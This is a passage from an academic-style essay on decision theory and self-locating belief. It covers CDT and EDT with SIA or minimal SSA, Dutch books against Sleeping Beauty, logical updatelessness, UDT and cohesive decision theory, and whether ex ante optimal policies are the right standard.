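| GGT with weights 0.8 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |

For any problem with differentiable dependence functions, Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT with GGT permits a policy if and only if no small shift from it towards any act would raise ex ante utility to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. When a simulation model exists, GGT can reproduce its credences by using the number of simulations as the weight. But the weight can be smaller than the number of simulations any model would need, so it isn't always a count of possible copies.

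The theorem extends Taylor's result a long way, but the table makes it hard to regard the credences as ordinary beliefs. Dorothea's credence that she is herself can be one-third, one-sixth or almost zero, without any change in her evidence or in what she may do. To choose the weights, she also has to know how every dependant would respond to a change in her policy, and with that knowledge she could calculate the best policy directly. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they want beliefs that justify good policies, not just the policies themselves, but the theorem provides no independent evidence for those beliefs.

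### When no beliefs will do

GGT requires a differentiable dependence function, but some dependence functions are discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for such functions, no theory of self-locating beliefs that satisfies two conditions can always make CDT permit the ex ante optimum.

- It is *faithful*. If the problem contains an exact copy of the agent that has a positive probability of acting, the agent gives some credence to being that copy, and thinks that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it.
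- It is not *fanciful*. The agent gives no credence to being in a state that has zero probability under the policy it expects to follow.

GGT satisfies both conditions wherever it applies. In the counterexample, a perfect predictor poisoned a bottle of wine yesterday if it foresaw that the agent would drink with any probability p above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The predictor's dependence function is 0 at p = 0 and 1 everywhere else, so the best policy is never to drink.

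Suppose the agent expects to follow the best policy, which is not to drink. If it is in the predictor's place, its act makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink, whatever is in the bottle. If it is the real agent, the wine is safe. Under a faithful theory, the agent must give some credence to being the real agent, and under a theory that isn't fanciful, it can't think that the wine might be poisoned. It therefore expects to gain by drinking, so an agent that follows CDT won't keep to the best policy.

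A fanciful theory of self-locating beliefs could justify the policy, because the real agent would have no reason to drink if it thought the wine had at least a 1 in 101 chance of being poisoned. But Cooper and colleagues don't let self-locating beliefs depend on the payoffs, so the same belief would have to work for every penalty. If the poison were only slightly unpleasant, with a utility of −0.01, the agent would need to be 99% sure that the wine was poisoned. To have no reason to drink whatever the penalty, it would have to be certain that the wine was poisoned, while also expecting to follow a policy that guarantees the wine is safe.

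A further result drops the second condition and covers dependence functions shaped like staircases. If a theory always makes CDT permit the optimum, it must make CDT permit every policy that randomises in some of these problems. All the policies on the same step have the same effect on the dependant, and each can be optimal under a range of payoffs. Beliefs that don't depend on the payoffs can keep the agent indifferent across that range only if its acts make no difference, in which case the test excludes nothing.

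The wine case requires a predictor that can distinguish a zero probability of drinking from one in a billion, which may be unrealistic. If the probability of poison instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the probability of drinking, p, rises from 0 to 0.01, the agent's best policy is to drink about once in 20,000 times, and GGT permits it. But a less discerning predictor's response can also jump. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works out the agent's policy and fills the opaque box if the probability of one-boxing is at least 1/2. The best policy is to one-box exactly half the time, which is worth $1,000,500. Always one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, but a small change from that policy wouldn't alter the prediction, so on GGT's account the agent has no causal reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Away from the jump, the only policy that CDT permits is always to take both boxes, which is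 worth $1,000.

### Shared random numbers

The theorems also assume that each random choice is independent of the others once the dependants' policies are fixed. Without this assumption, the approach can fail even when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent.

Cooper and colleagues show this with an "adversarial offer". An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. Beforehand, a predictor simulated the agent and put $3 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. If the simulated agent took neither, the predictor put the $3 in one of the boxes at random.

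If the real agent and the copy randomise independently, the best policy is to take either box with equal probability. The agent then finds the $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If both use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice, so the real agent pays $1 for an empty box whenever it takes one, and the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to follow this policy thinks that the $3 is in a random box. If it is the real agent, it expects to gain 50 cents by taking one. If it is the copy, its act doesn't matter, since the real agent won't take anything. CDT therefore rejects the best policy as long as the agent gives some positive credence to being real.

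Starting from a different expectation about its own behaviour doesn't help the agent. Whatever it expects the copy to do, taking one of the boxes looks better than taking neither, because the less likely the copy is to take a box, the more likely that box is to contain the money.

In the simulation models, each simulated agent treats its act as a sample from its policy, and a variant of the offer shows why. It may seem natural for the agent to suppose instead that the predictor will treat its act as its whole policy, since a predictor with access to the agent's source code might read off its probabilities directly. Suppose a predictor runs four simulations and fills a box only if all four do the same thing. The best policy is to take a box about 4.6% of the time and, when taking one, to choose one of the two, say box 1, roughly 79% of the time. The real agent would rather take box 2, which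 is more likely to contain the money. A simulated agent that thought its act counted as its whole policy would also choose box 2, since that would put $3 in box 1, which the real agent usually chooses when it takes a box under the best policy. Both therefore abandon that policy. If each simulated agent instead treats its act as one of four samples, CDT permits the best policy.

### A Dutch book against evidential Beauties

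Oesterheld's matching theorem for EDT depends on the assumption that the agent's act on one observation gives no evidence about its acts on others. Conitzer devised a Dutch book that works against a Sleeping Beauty who thinks she would act the same way on different observations.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets the first waking. A coin toss makes Monday's room white or black. A second toss makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour, so there are four equally likely sequences of rooms. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, the bookmaker offers her a second bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey.

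| | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday's bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected gain of 1, so she buys it. If she wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, grey". White occurs exactly once in each of the other sequences, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a credence of 1/3. The chance of "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A CDT agent values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An EDT agent takes her acceptance as evidence that she also accepts in a black room, and counts both wins:

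2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

She accepts, and she would accept in a black room by the same reasoning, so she loses 2 whatever happens. Before the experiment, the policy of always accepting the second bet has an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

She goes wrong because she lets her choice in the white room settle what she does in black rooms after she has already discarded the sequence in which accepting in a black room loses money. Conitzer calls this a selection bias. Minimal SSA can't offset the double counting here, because each colour occurs at most once and the rule gives the same credences as SIA.

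An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that a choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Oesterheld's theorem assumes that it isn't, which would make the second bet worth −2 again. Conitzer finds the denial unreasonable, because if we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we expect them to treat people on their right kindly too. We can imagine a brain scan showing that Beauty uses different parts of her brain in rooms of different colours, but we can equally imagine one showing that colour doesn't influence her decisions. The Dutch book needs only the second case, and it still works if she is 99% sure, rather than certain, that she would choose the same way in both colours of room.

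The bookmaker also doesn't exploit hidden information. He can go through the same wakings and memory loss as Beauty, and she can know his whole strategy in advance. The argument works without memory loss too. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who bet from a joint account without communicating. One wakes in white rooms and the other in black rooms. They accept the same bets, and together they are sure to lose. Conitzer concedes that a sure loss shared by two agents is less clearly a sign of irrationality, although these two want exactly the same thing.

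Conitzer's Dutch book weakens a common defence of halfing. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer who adopts EDT for this reason escapes Hitchcock's bets but becomes vulnerable to Conitzer's, unless she also treats her choices in rooms of different colours as unconnected.

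Oesterheld acknowledged the problem and proposed that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with it, even if the observations differ. Beauty would then regard both white-room and black-room wakings as possible locations for herself. All four sequences contain at least one such waking, so minimal SSA would leave the probability of "opposite" at 1/2. She would value the second bet at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, its ex ante value, and refuse it.

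The drawback is that she sees a white room and still gives a credence of 1/4 to "black, grey", in which there is no white room. Cooper and colleagues accept a similar consequence for CDT. They leave observations out of their main setting partly because prisoner twins might wear shoes of different colours. An agent that looked at its shoes and concluded that it couldn't be its twin would lose the beliefs that let CDT reach the optimum. In both proposals, the agent reaches the updateless answer by not fully updating on what it sees. Wei Dai had similarly suggested, in a comment on Taylor's post, that an EDT agent would come close to UDT1.0 if it stopped discarding histories and had realistic beliefs about its linked choices.

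### Predictors that the agent can out-calculate

Taylor ended her post with a class of problems she couldn't see how to extend her theorem to. Her example was *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reliably predict what the agent will do by analysing its program. The agent can run the predictor and learn its prediction.

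Suppose the agent's program first computes the prediction and then picks the best act given that prediction. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was, so the program always takes both. The predictor can work this out from the program's structure without running it, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. A simpler program that takes one box without calculating anything gets $1,000,000. The first agent has more computing power but gets $999,000 less, because it uses that power to compute the prediction and then picks the best act given the result.

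An agent that ignores observations when it weighs possible worlds can still make this mistake, because it can calculate the prediction from the predictor's program. Once it treats the result as settled, one-boxing appears only to forgo $1,000. To take one box, it must choose its policy as it would have before working out the prediction. An agent that did this would be *logically updateless*, because it would set aside what it has calculated as well as what it has observed.

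Counterfactual mugging raises the same issue if Omega replaces the coin with the parity of the millionth digit of π. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and rewards willing payers if it is even, and the digit is in fact odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each parity a probability of 1/2 and value paying at $4,950. An agent that has calculated it knows that an even digit is mathematically impossible. If its prior already includes all of mathematics, it assigns that case a probability of zero even ex ante and refuses to pay.

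Self-locating beliefs help less here than with a coin. Omega can mislead a copy about how a coin landed, but a copy that calculates the digit correctly gets the same answer as the real agent. To find out what the agent would do after getting a different answer, Omega would have to tamper with the copy's calculation. The agent would then need to doubt its own arithmetic, just as the agent in transparent Newcomb doubts that the money in front of it is real.

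Dependence functions don't remove the difficulty. One could write down a function giving the weak predictor's conclusion for every policy, and if it were smooth enough, GGT would supply suitable credences. But Cooper and colleagues take the function as given, whereas an agent in this problem has to work out what the predictor would have concluded about a program the agent doesn't run. FDT also leaves open this question about logical counterfactuals. Demski at first hoped to treat counterfactual reasoning and logical updatelessness as separate problems, with a simple account of the first and all the hard cases assigned to the second, but he later thought this separation was very likely a mistake.

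A logically updateless agent also needs a point in its reasoning from which to choose its policy. If that point comes before it has done any mathematics, it may not know enough to predict what its policies would lead to. If the point comes much later, it may already have calculated the fact that it needed to leave open. This choice doesn't arise in Taylor's environments, because they specify every transition probability in advance and the agent is uncertain only about which state it is in.

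## Is the policy that looks best in advance the right standard?

The standard applied to CDT and EDT so far is whether they permit ex ante optimal policies. But an agent usually acts after it has observed something. Before Omega tossed the coin, the policy of paying was worth $4,950. An agent that knows the coin landed tails has already lost that gamble, so why should it still choose by what the policy was worth before the toss?

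### Agents that would bind themselves

The main argument for the ex ante standard is that CDT and EDT agents would often bind themselves to the policy that looks best in advance if they could. Meacham (2010) discusses several examples in *Binding and Its Consequences*, including one that Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, so quickly that he finishes in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so if Eve regards her choices as independent, she should take each piece according to both CDT and EDT. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she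 could bind herself at the start, she would commit to stopping after some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

Binding can also protect an agent from being harmed by true information. In a case from Arntzenius (2008), the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each of ten games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each game, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win its bet. An EDT agent that hears it will win bets on the Red Sox, to win $2 rather than $1. If it hears it will lose, it also bets on the Red Sox, to lose $1 rather than $2. It expects to lose $7 over the ten games, while an agent that always bet on the Yankees would expect to win $7. The EDT agent would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game not to hear the predictor.

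A CDT agent ignores the predictor and backs the Yankees, but CDT has problems in other cases. Suppose Death has predicted which of two cities a man will go to, and is waiting there. The man starts halfway between them, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. Whenever he has walked far enough towards one city to think that Death is there, he should turn round, according to CDT. He can foresee that he will wander, thirsty, for four hours and then go to one of the cities anyway.

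In each case the agent can see the loss coming, as Beauty can when a bookmaker offers her a Dutch book. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne still don't blame the decision theories. They think agents lose in such situations because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability isn't a failure of rationality. Meacham calls the underlying idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves.

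He rejects it. If Eve can bind herself, she has more options, so she faces a different problem, and good advice in that problem doesn't excuse bad advice in the original one. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding. But some can, and Meacham constructs one, *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to act on the strategy S that has the highest value of

Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

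Here w runs over possible worlds, iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory's two versions are very close to updateless CDT and updateless EDT. The agent needs no willpower or earlier resolution, because the theory recommends what the agent would have bound itself to do. Similar theories by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen do rely on earlier plans. They require Eve to stop taking pieces if she had planned to stop.

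People often asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences and not by its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the question assumes the standard theory is right. If it means something else, we have to compare the theories by their verdicts. That is a fair reply, but the ex ante standard must then be judged by its verdicts too, and some of them are strange. For example, under cohesive decision theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she expects to give in and drink there, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

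### What the agent knows when it acts

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher case. In one version, an agent must open one of two transparent boxes. Opening the right-hand box means a few hours of cleaning. The left-hand box contains a bomb if a predictor predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would open the right-hand box. Otherwise it is empty. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

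Judged in advance, the policy of opening the left-hand box saves hours of cleaning and carries a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death. Unless dying is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning, an agent following UDT will open the box even when it can see the bomb, and burn to death. Many people regard this as a refutation of UDT. Defenders reply that an agent with this policy will almost certainly never see the bomb, but that does not help an agent that does see it.

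In other cases the agent's observation rules nothing out, but a different policy has a higher expected utility given that observation. Suppose a fair coin puts a forgetful driver on a road with one junction or a road with two. All the junctions look alike. He gets 7 for leaving at the first junction he reaches, 12 for driving past both junctions on the long road, and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Value before the toss | Value at a junction, SIA | Value at a junction, minimal SSA |
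|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Always continue | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Always exiting is the best policy in advance, but CDT with SIA permits both always exiting and always continuing. A driver who expects always to continue meets two junctions on the long road and one on the short, so SIA gives him a credence of 2/3 in the long road, and continuing looks better to him than it did before he set out. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that such reversals can happen, and suggested that the puzzle comes down to the old disagreement over counterfactual mugging.

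Minimal SSA avoids the reversal here because the driver meets a junction on either road, but it isn't guaranteed to do so with several observations. Oesterheld told Wei Dai that an agent may prefer one policy after one observation and a different policy after another, so it needs the ex ante perspective to rank whole policies consistently. This is a good reason to plan from that perspective. Whether it is also a reason to carry out the plan depends on how much an agent's earlier and later selves owe each other.

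Brian Hedden (2015) thinks no special rational requirement links a person's earlier and later selves. Different people can each act rationally and predictably end up worse off together, and he holds that the same is true of one person at different times. If he is right, a Dutch book that needs bets on two days doesn't show that either day's choice was irrational. Briggs makes the narrower claim that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, while others show only that an agent suspects its later beliefs won't fit its earlier ones. Someone who expects to lose her memory, for example, is right to suspect this.

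### A defence of updating

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Anthony, applies this reasoning to EDT with SIA, the pairing that did worst in the absent-minded driver's problem. He also defends EDT with a broader form of SSA, which favours worlds where a larger *share* of all observations match one's own.

His opponents object that a bookmaker can exploit Beauty if she combines EDT with SIA, and that such an agent seems to count the same fact twice. To illustrate the double counting, he quotes a case from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which an agent checks a mathematical statement on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent do this, each starting with a credence of 1/2 in the statement. A copy whose calculator shows "true" becomes 99% sure. If it also counts the winnings and losses of every copy that sees the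 same answer, it reasons that 99 copies win if the statement is true and only one loses if it is false, so it will risk up to $9,801 to win $1. Christiano thinks it should bet at 99% odds, which means risking no more than $99.

The reply to the Dutch book starts with Beauty's options. In the version described earlier, she loses $4 if she accepts both Sunday's bet and the bets offered when she wakes.

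- If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet. She sees that the combination loses money and commits to Sunday's bet alone.
- If she can't commit, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads and that she will choose alike at every waking. By those beliefs the waking bet is good, whether or not she took the one on Sunday.

So she isn't exploited when she has a chance to prevent it. Anthony argues that an agent can commit to ignoring her later beliefs and still endorse them, because EDT ranks only the available acts. A commitment removes some of those acts, and she can use her beliefs to choose among the rest.

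He can't refute someone who holds, as a basic principle, that every choice should be ex ante optimal. But he points out that the Dutch book adds no support for this principle, because only people who already accept it will see the loss as a sign of irrationality. He doesn't accept it himself. Once the coin has landed, he says, the world in which it landed the other way doesn't exist. If the evidence favours one world, and that world also contains more agents whose choices are correlated with his, he sees no reason to ignore either fact.

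He next argues that EDT with minimal SSA doesn't always choose the policy that looks best in advance either. Ten people sit in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may accept a deal that pays $(1 + C) on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, a person's expected gain from a policy of accepting is ½ × 1/10 × (1 + C) − ½, which is positive only if C is above 9. The table shows when an EDT agent in a red jacket accepts.

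| Whose payoffs the agent counts | With minimal SSA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own | C above 0 | C above 9 |
| Everyone's, with all choices linked | C above 9 | C above 99 |

Each rule matches the ex ante answer in only one of the two rows. An agent might count only its own payoff because it is selfish, or because it thinks unconscious differences could lead the others to choose differently. Oesterheld's theorem excludes both possibilities by assumption, so the example doesn't contradict it. But the example does show that someone who picks beliefs for their ex ante results must pick different beliefs for selfish and unselfish agents.

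Anthony finds this bizarre. The probability that the coin landed heads shouldn't depend on whether Beauty is generous, or on how much weight she gives to evidential connections between acts. Someone undecided between CDT and EDT would have to adjust that probability as her view of decision theory changed. This is his best argument, because it doesn't depend on any view about Dutch books.

He therefore looks for reasons to update that have nothing to do with bets. For any world w and observation x, he writes the probability that "I" observe x in w as

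P(I exist | w) × (observers in w who see x) / (all observers in w)

This treats "I" as equally likely to be any observer in w. If I was bound to exist in w, the result is the broader form of SSA. If I was more likely to exist the more observers w contains, the total number of observers cancels out and the result is SIA. A defender of minimal SSA would reject the starting assumption and say that I could only have been the person I am. Anthony concedes that this view has some merit. One reader complained that he had merely assumed the alternative. The complaint is largely right, but he claims only that the case for updating is plausible.

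The same reader compared using EDT with SIA to mixing purple paint by following two instructions, one to add red before the blue and one to add it after. Either works alone, but someone who follows both adds red twice and doesn't get purple. Likewise, one can account for Beauty's second waking in her probabilities or in her payoffs, but not in both. The comparison is apt if the aim is to match ex ante odds. Anthony answered that this was never his aim, and that a theory of belief and a theory of choice are not alternative ways to reach the same result.

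### Self-regarding values and the choice of a prior

Wei Dai raised a different difficulty. An agent often expects that its later self will know more but will also want different things, because that self will update or will care specially about itself. Values that refer to "me" or "now" are called *indexical*. If the agent doesn't want to fix its later choices in detail, it has reason to turn itself into an updateless agent without indexical values. Agents that can do this will, and their updateless descendants will then make most later decisions in the universe. If updating on self-locating evidence is correct, it seems odd that almost nobody will be doing it. Dai suggested that perhaps it is correct for beings with indexical values, and we happen to be among the few that have them.

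This did not trouble Anthony. He agreed that an agent should make itself updateless when it expects to benefit, but only relative to the beliefs it has at that time. Those beliefs already reflect whatever it learnt earlier, including self-locating evidence. The later agents don't update because their predecessors bound them, and nobody has bound him. He also said he doesn't care about counterfactual worlds.

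Wei Dai then asked what makes the moment of conversion special. Suppose someone resolves today that, if philosophers ever vindicate updatelessness, he will adopt it relative to today's beliefs. If they do, he might reflect that at fifteen he would have made the same resolution had he known about the idea. Dai asked why he shouldn't then act as if he had made it at fifteen. Anthony replied that this would correct a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which isn't his standpoint now.

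The question is awkward for both of them because, if a person may go back to a commitment he never made, there is no obvious limit to how far back he may go. Meacham noticed the same problem and thought it arbitrary to use an agent's literal first credences. He preferred "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have with no evidence at all. But an agent that gives up all its evidence also gives up what it knows about which predictors are common, and UDT's advice on counterfactual mugging depends on that knowledge.

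The exchange also shows that UDT cannot directly express a wish that things go well for *this* copy of the agent, because its utility function scores whole histories of the world. An agent with such wishes can reject UDT's recommendation without making any error about probabilities.

### Do successful bets support SIA?

Unlike CDT with minimal SSA, CDT with SIA permits every ex ante optimal policy. It is risky to infer from this that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, and Conitzer gives an example that shows why this kind of inference is risky.

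Beauty wakes three times, without remembering the other wakings, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. She is convinced that she does the same thing at both of the other wakings. Whichever thing that is, pressing Right now gains her $100, so CDT tells her to press Right. She does so every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200. (If she can randomise, CDT also permits the best policy, which is to press Right about 15% of the time, for an average of about $221.)

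Conitzer then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% it lands heads and the game is as before. With probability 1% it lands tails, and Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. She wakes three times either way, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 99%. With that credence, she presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly gave heads only 1%, she would press Left and average $201. Nobody would call her false belief correct because she makes more money with it.

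In additive games, where choices don't interact, this can't happen, and a CDT agent does best by thirding. Even so, Conitzer doesn't think the result settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise expected payoff according to her present beliefs, regardless of which policy was best on Sunday. To remove the difference between the two goals, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few moments and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. Her choices should then reflect her beliefs. But the assumptions are so restrictive that he doubts we could learn anything from the bets that we couldn't learn from the original problem.

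A more basic obstacle is that EDT with minimal SSA also permits every optimal policy in a memoryless Cartesian environment. If permitting these policies supports SIA for a causal reasoner, it equally supports minimal SSA for an evidential one. The theorems support combinations of a belief rule and a decision theory, so they can favour one belief rule only for someone who has already chosen a decision theory.

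Briggs reached this conclusion about Dutch books and scoring rules, but also had an independent argument for thirding from irrelevant details, such as the colour of a slip of paper. Briggs then argues that because thirding goes with CDT, a point in favour of thirding is also a point in favour of CDT. (An early version of the paper swaps the two decision theories in this last step, which must be a slip.) The inference from thirding to CDT is weaker than the argument for thirding, because someone convinced by EDT could just as well treat the connection as a reason to put up with the halfer rule's instability.

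Many philosophers would rather address the question without bets. Evidentialism, which Pettigrew discusses in *Précis and Replies to Briggs, Joyce, and Kotzen* (2018), is the view that a person's credences should match the support her total evidence gives. Schwarz (2025) asks how Beauty should update to maximize the expected accuracy of her new beliefs, given that she is bound to lose information if the coin lands tails. Measuring accuracy doesn't involve payoffs, but it still requires deciding whether two inaccurate wakings on tails count as one error or two. Briggs found that the answer depends on decision theory here as well.

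### The driver who takes the inferior exit

In Wei Dai's own driver example, the driver leaves at the first exit and gets 1, when driving past both exits would yield 2. This makes a strong case against CDT with SIA as a complete theory of choice. A ratificationist, who uses the theory only to test policies, can accept the example because the test is not meant to find the best policy. Something else then has to select a policy from those that pass.

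The obvious selection rule is to take the ratifiable policy with the highest ex ante utility. By Taylor's theorem, this always gives an optimal UDT policy. But the causal test then doesn't affect the choice, because it never rules out a policy that the ex ante standard would have chosen. The driver also cannot wait until he is on the road to select a policy. In the earlier example, where a coin decides between a long and a short road, both policies pass the test. But a driver with SIA beliefs who selected at a junction would choose the policy of always continuing, because it is worth 8 to him there and exiting is worth 7.

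Aumann, Hart and Perry's view that the driver coordinates his choices before he leaves is a partial answer. A driver who planned his trip would set off expecting to pass both exits, and CDT would then give him no reason to change his mind. Wei Dai's complaint still applies to a driver who reaches a junction without a plan. His evidence doesn't require him to expect that he will exit, and he could work out that a different expectation would be just as self-confirming and have twice the payoff.

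### Commitments and acts

Some people think that UDT and CDT don't compete, because UDT is a theory of commitment, while CDT and EDT are theories of what to do when no commitment applies. *Embedded Agency* describes UDT similarly, as the view that an agent should do what its earlier self would have committed to. Christiano has likewise suggested that much of the disagreement between academic philosophers and the LessWrong writers is about what decision theory is for.

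A standard example is a man dying in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take him to the city only if she foresees that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is at the cash machine, paying gains him nothing. A CDT agent would keep the money at that point, but in the desert it would have committed itself to paying if it could. Both choices can be right if the first is judged as a single act and the second as a commitment made in advance. An agent can even make one general commitment, to do from now on whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance. It will then behave much as a UDT agent does in problems that arise later, without having to claim that paying at the cash machine, or opening the box with the bomb, is rational as a single act.

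This removes much of the disagreement, but some remains. The agent still needs counterfactuals to work out which commitments are good. If a predictor filled Newcomb's boxes before the agent was born, as Meacham imagines, an EDT agent will commit to one-boxing and a CDT agent won't.

Some agents never had the chance to commit themselves, as in Nesov's problem. Anthony thinks that an agent "born into" such a problem shouldn't pay. UDT and, given suitable initial credences, cohesive decision theory both imply that it should. The theories therefore disagree about the same act, at the same moment, by an agent with the same evidence.

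Meacham distinguishes commitments that change one's options from commitments made by resolve. If the man in the desert signs a contract that takes the $1,000 from his account automatically, he has no choice left to make in the city, so CDT and UDT don't conflict. But people usually commit themselves just by making up their minds. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, points out that such a decision doesn't physically force anyone to act later. It seems to bind through its rational authority. The man at the cash machine can therefore still walk away, and has to decide whether his earlier resolution gives him a reason to pay. Under CDT, only what paying would now cause matters, so the resolution gives him no reason to pay unless he cares about keeping his word.
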